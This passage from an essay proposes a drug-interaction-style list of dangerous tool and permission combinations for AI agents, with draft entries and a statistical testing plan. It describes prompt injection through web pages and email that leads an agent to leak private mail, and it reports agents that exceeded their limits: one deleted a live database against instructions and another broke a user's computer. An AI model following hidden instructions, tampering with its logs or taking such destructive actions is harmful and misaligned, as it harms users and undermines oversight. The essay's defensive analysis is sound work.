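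Logs are another advantage. A complete log shows everything the agent read and every call it made, whereas a doctor investigating a patient's fall must rely on memory and perhaps a blood test. Pustozerova and colleagues want to protect these logs from tampering, because a compromised agent might try to alter them. Keeping logs also raises a privacy problem, since a full log of an email assistant contains the email. Ezell and colleagues note that OpenAI and Anthropic let some approved customers use their models without storing any data by default, which may leave nothing to investigate later.

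Removing a permission is also quicker than stopping a drug. A patient who has taken a benzodiazepine for years usually has to reduce the dose slowly, and amiodarone, which Beers lists as risky to combine with warfarin, can stay in the body for months. An administrator can revoke an agent's email permission in seconds and be certain that the email tool no longer works, but the agent may still be able to send information through another tool.

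These advantages matter more because the case for the drug lists is itself fairly modest. The Beers panel rated the evidence as only moderate for 11 of its 12 combinations, the listed drugs account for a small share of emergency hospitalizations from drug harm, and the larger trials of such advice haven't shown that it reduces injuries. A list for agents could be worth having even if it started with weak evidence, as long as its developers took the chance to test it properly.

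### Who could maintain a list

OWASP, a nonprofit known for its lists of common software weaknesses, is an obvious candidate. In December 2025 it published a Top 10 for agentic applications, with categories such as goal hijacking, tool misuse, and abuse of identity and privileges. These categories describe how an agent fails and don't specify which permissions to keep apart. For example, tool misuse covers an agent that uses a legitimate tool unsafely while staying within its permissions. This category helps classify incidents but doesn't help developers decide which permissions to withhold.

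The categories also overlap a lot. Kumar and colleagues matched 451 of their records to the Top 10, and 350 fitted more than one category. Shen and colleagues complain that a rug pull falls under several categories without matching any of them precisely. They also object that MITRE's catalogue of attack techniques deals with actions such as file access and can't easily represent an attack made of persuasive text, and that the risk framework from NIST, the American standards agency, doesn't list individual threats.

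The MCP interest group on tool labels includes Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon's cloud division, Cloudflare and Anthropic, which build both clients and servers. The maintainers have suggested that the group ask whether each proposed label helps people reason about combinations of tools. They also suggest that developers try out a new label privately first, then bring evidence from actual use when they propose it as a standard. This would be a sensible way to test a label for private data.

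But the group has no binding powers, and its Model Context Protocol charter from April 2026 names only four members and leaves undecided how often they will meet. The group deals with labels for MCP tools, so a command tool that a company builds directly into its agent would be outside its scope.

Standards bodies are working on related problems. Pustozerova and colleagues mention ISO and IEC documents on controlling and overseeing AI systems, and work elsewhere on how agents communicate. They found no standard for reporting security incidents involving agents. A common report format might be the most useful thing these bodies could contribute, because whoever wrote a list of risky tool and permission combinations would depend on it.

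OWASP seems the best publisher for the list because it isn't tied to one protocol, and the interest group could supply the labels. OWASP couldn't force companies to share their logs, but the American Geriatrics Society has no power over drug companies either. The society relies on studies that others publish and on data that regulators and insurers collect. Finding that kind of evidence for an agent list would be much harder than finding a publisher.

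Any panel would also need rules on conflicts of interest. Kumar and colleagues disclose that their employer sells security products for agents, and many other experts are in a similar position. A panel could easily copy the Beers panel's practice of keeping members out of discussions where they have a conflict.

### Two draft entries

The tables in *American Geriatrics Society 2023 updated AGS Beers Criteria* (2023) give a rationale, a recommendation, the quality of evidence and the strength of the recommendation. The two entries below use the same format and add alternatives and a review date. They are only illustrations, and no panel has discussed or approved them.

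| | Web reading, private mail and unrestricted sending | Unrestricted command access |
|---|---|---|
| Applies to | An agent that can open web pages, read private mail and send messages to any address in one session | An agent that can run any command on a computer that holds secrets or can reach live systems |
| Rationale | A stranger can hide instructions in a web page or an email. If the agent follows them, it can search the mail and send out what it finds. | Commands can do the work of tools that the owner has blocked. Agents have also caused damage with them by mistake. |
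| Advice | Avoid. Removing only the web tool or only the sending tool is not enough. | Avoid |
| Exceptions | Mailboxes that contain nothing private; closed tests with invented mail | Urgent repairs that an engineer supervises, on a system with a recent, separate backup |
| Alternatives | Use the web in a session without mail. In the mail session, have the agent write plain-text drafts for the owner to send. | Run commands in a sandbox without secrets and with a restricted network. Give the agent read-only access to live data. |
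| Quality of evidence | Low | Low |
| Strength of recommendation | Strong | Strong for live systems, weak for a developer's own computer |
| Review date | June 2027, or sooner if a major model or a new way of sending data appears | June 2027, or sooner if a major model or a new type of sandbox appears |

The advice in the first entry has to be stricter than it might seem, because the three tools overlap. Without the web tool, strangers can still reach the agent by email, and without the sending tool, the agent may still leak data through web addresses. Removing access to the mail would protect it, but an email assistant needs that access. The alternative in the table keeps mail access and removes both the web and sending tools, so the agent can still read and draft emails.

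The second entry draws on two incidents, neither of which required an attacker. In July 2025, a coding agent on the development platform Replit reportedly deleted a live database despite repeated instructions not to make changes. According to Kumar and colleagues, it had issued several consequential commands without approval for each one. Ezell and colleagues mention an agent with remote access to its user's computer that changed the system until the computer no longer worked.

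The quality of evidence is low for both entries because it consists mostly of demonstrations and of experiments in which researchers chose the tasks. The mechanism behind the first entry is hardly in doubt, but the rating refers to the size of the risk, which could be anywhere from trivial to serious with current models.

The first recommendation is strong anyway, because an owner can't get stolen mail back, and sending a draft takes a few seconds. The second entry has a split rating because many developers run agents on their own computers, and a sandbox can stop their projects from working. Many users would see a strong warning there, and most would probably learn to dismiss it.

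### Testing the draft on new incidents

The draft would catch the Replit deletion, but only because somebody wrote the second entry with that case in mind. A fairer test uses incidents that the authors had never seen:

1. The authors publish the list and stop changing it.
2. Researchers collect incidents that became public after that date, and merge reports of the same event.
3. Reviewers who haven't seen the list decide which incidents involved real harm from an agent's use of its tools.
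4. Other reviewers record the tools and permissions each agent had, again without seeing the list.
5. A program applies the list to those records and counts the matches.

Suppose the list catches 40 of 50 harmful incidents. Its sensitivity is then 80%, but a different set of 50 might have given a different result. The Wilson interval, which Kumar and colleagues use for their own percentages, gives a range for the true value:

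(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

- **p** is the share caught, here 0.8.
- **n** is the number of incidents, here 50.
- **z** is 1.96 for a 95% interval.

The interval is about 67% to 89%. With 160 of 200 incidents, it would be 74% to 85%, so quadrupling the number of incidents roughly halves the width.

The formula assumes that the incidents are independent. If ten of the 50 came from the same flaw in one product, the researchers would learn little more from them than from one. Kumar and colleagues' interval for the share of records with real harm was 20% to 29% when they treated the records as independent, but 15% to 38% when they allowed for clustering among records from the same website.

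The interval also assumes that future incidents will resemble the ones in the test. Suppose (again with invented figures) that the 50 incidents consist of 29 attacks, of which the list catches 27, and 21 mistakes without an attacker, of which it catches 13. If 40 of the next 50 incidents are mistakes and the list catches the same share of each kind as before, it will catch only about 34 incidents, or 68%. The interval also doesn't account for changes in how attackers work, which could lower the figure much further.

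Missing records could matter even more. Suppose the researchers find 80 harmful incidents but can establish the agent's permissions in only 50, and the list catches 40 of those 50. Its sensitivity across all 80 would be 50% if it missed the other 30 and 88% if it caught them all. In the current registry, permissions are unknown in every record, so the range would run from 0% to 100%.

Collecting 50 suitable incidents would take between 16 months and more than two and a half years at the rates in *The CASE Framework*, which has 37 failures from 2025 but only 11 from the first seven months of 2026. By then, many of the agents in the test would be out of date. Companies could speed up the collection by contributing incidents from their own logs, which would also solve much of the problem with missing permissions.

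To count false alarms as well, the researchers would need a sample of sessions in which nothing went wrong, and incident databases don't contain any.
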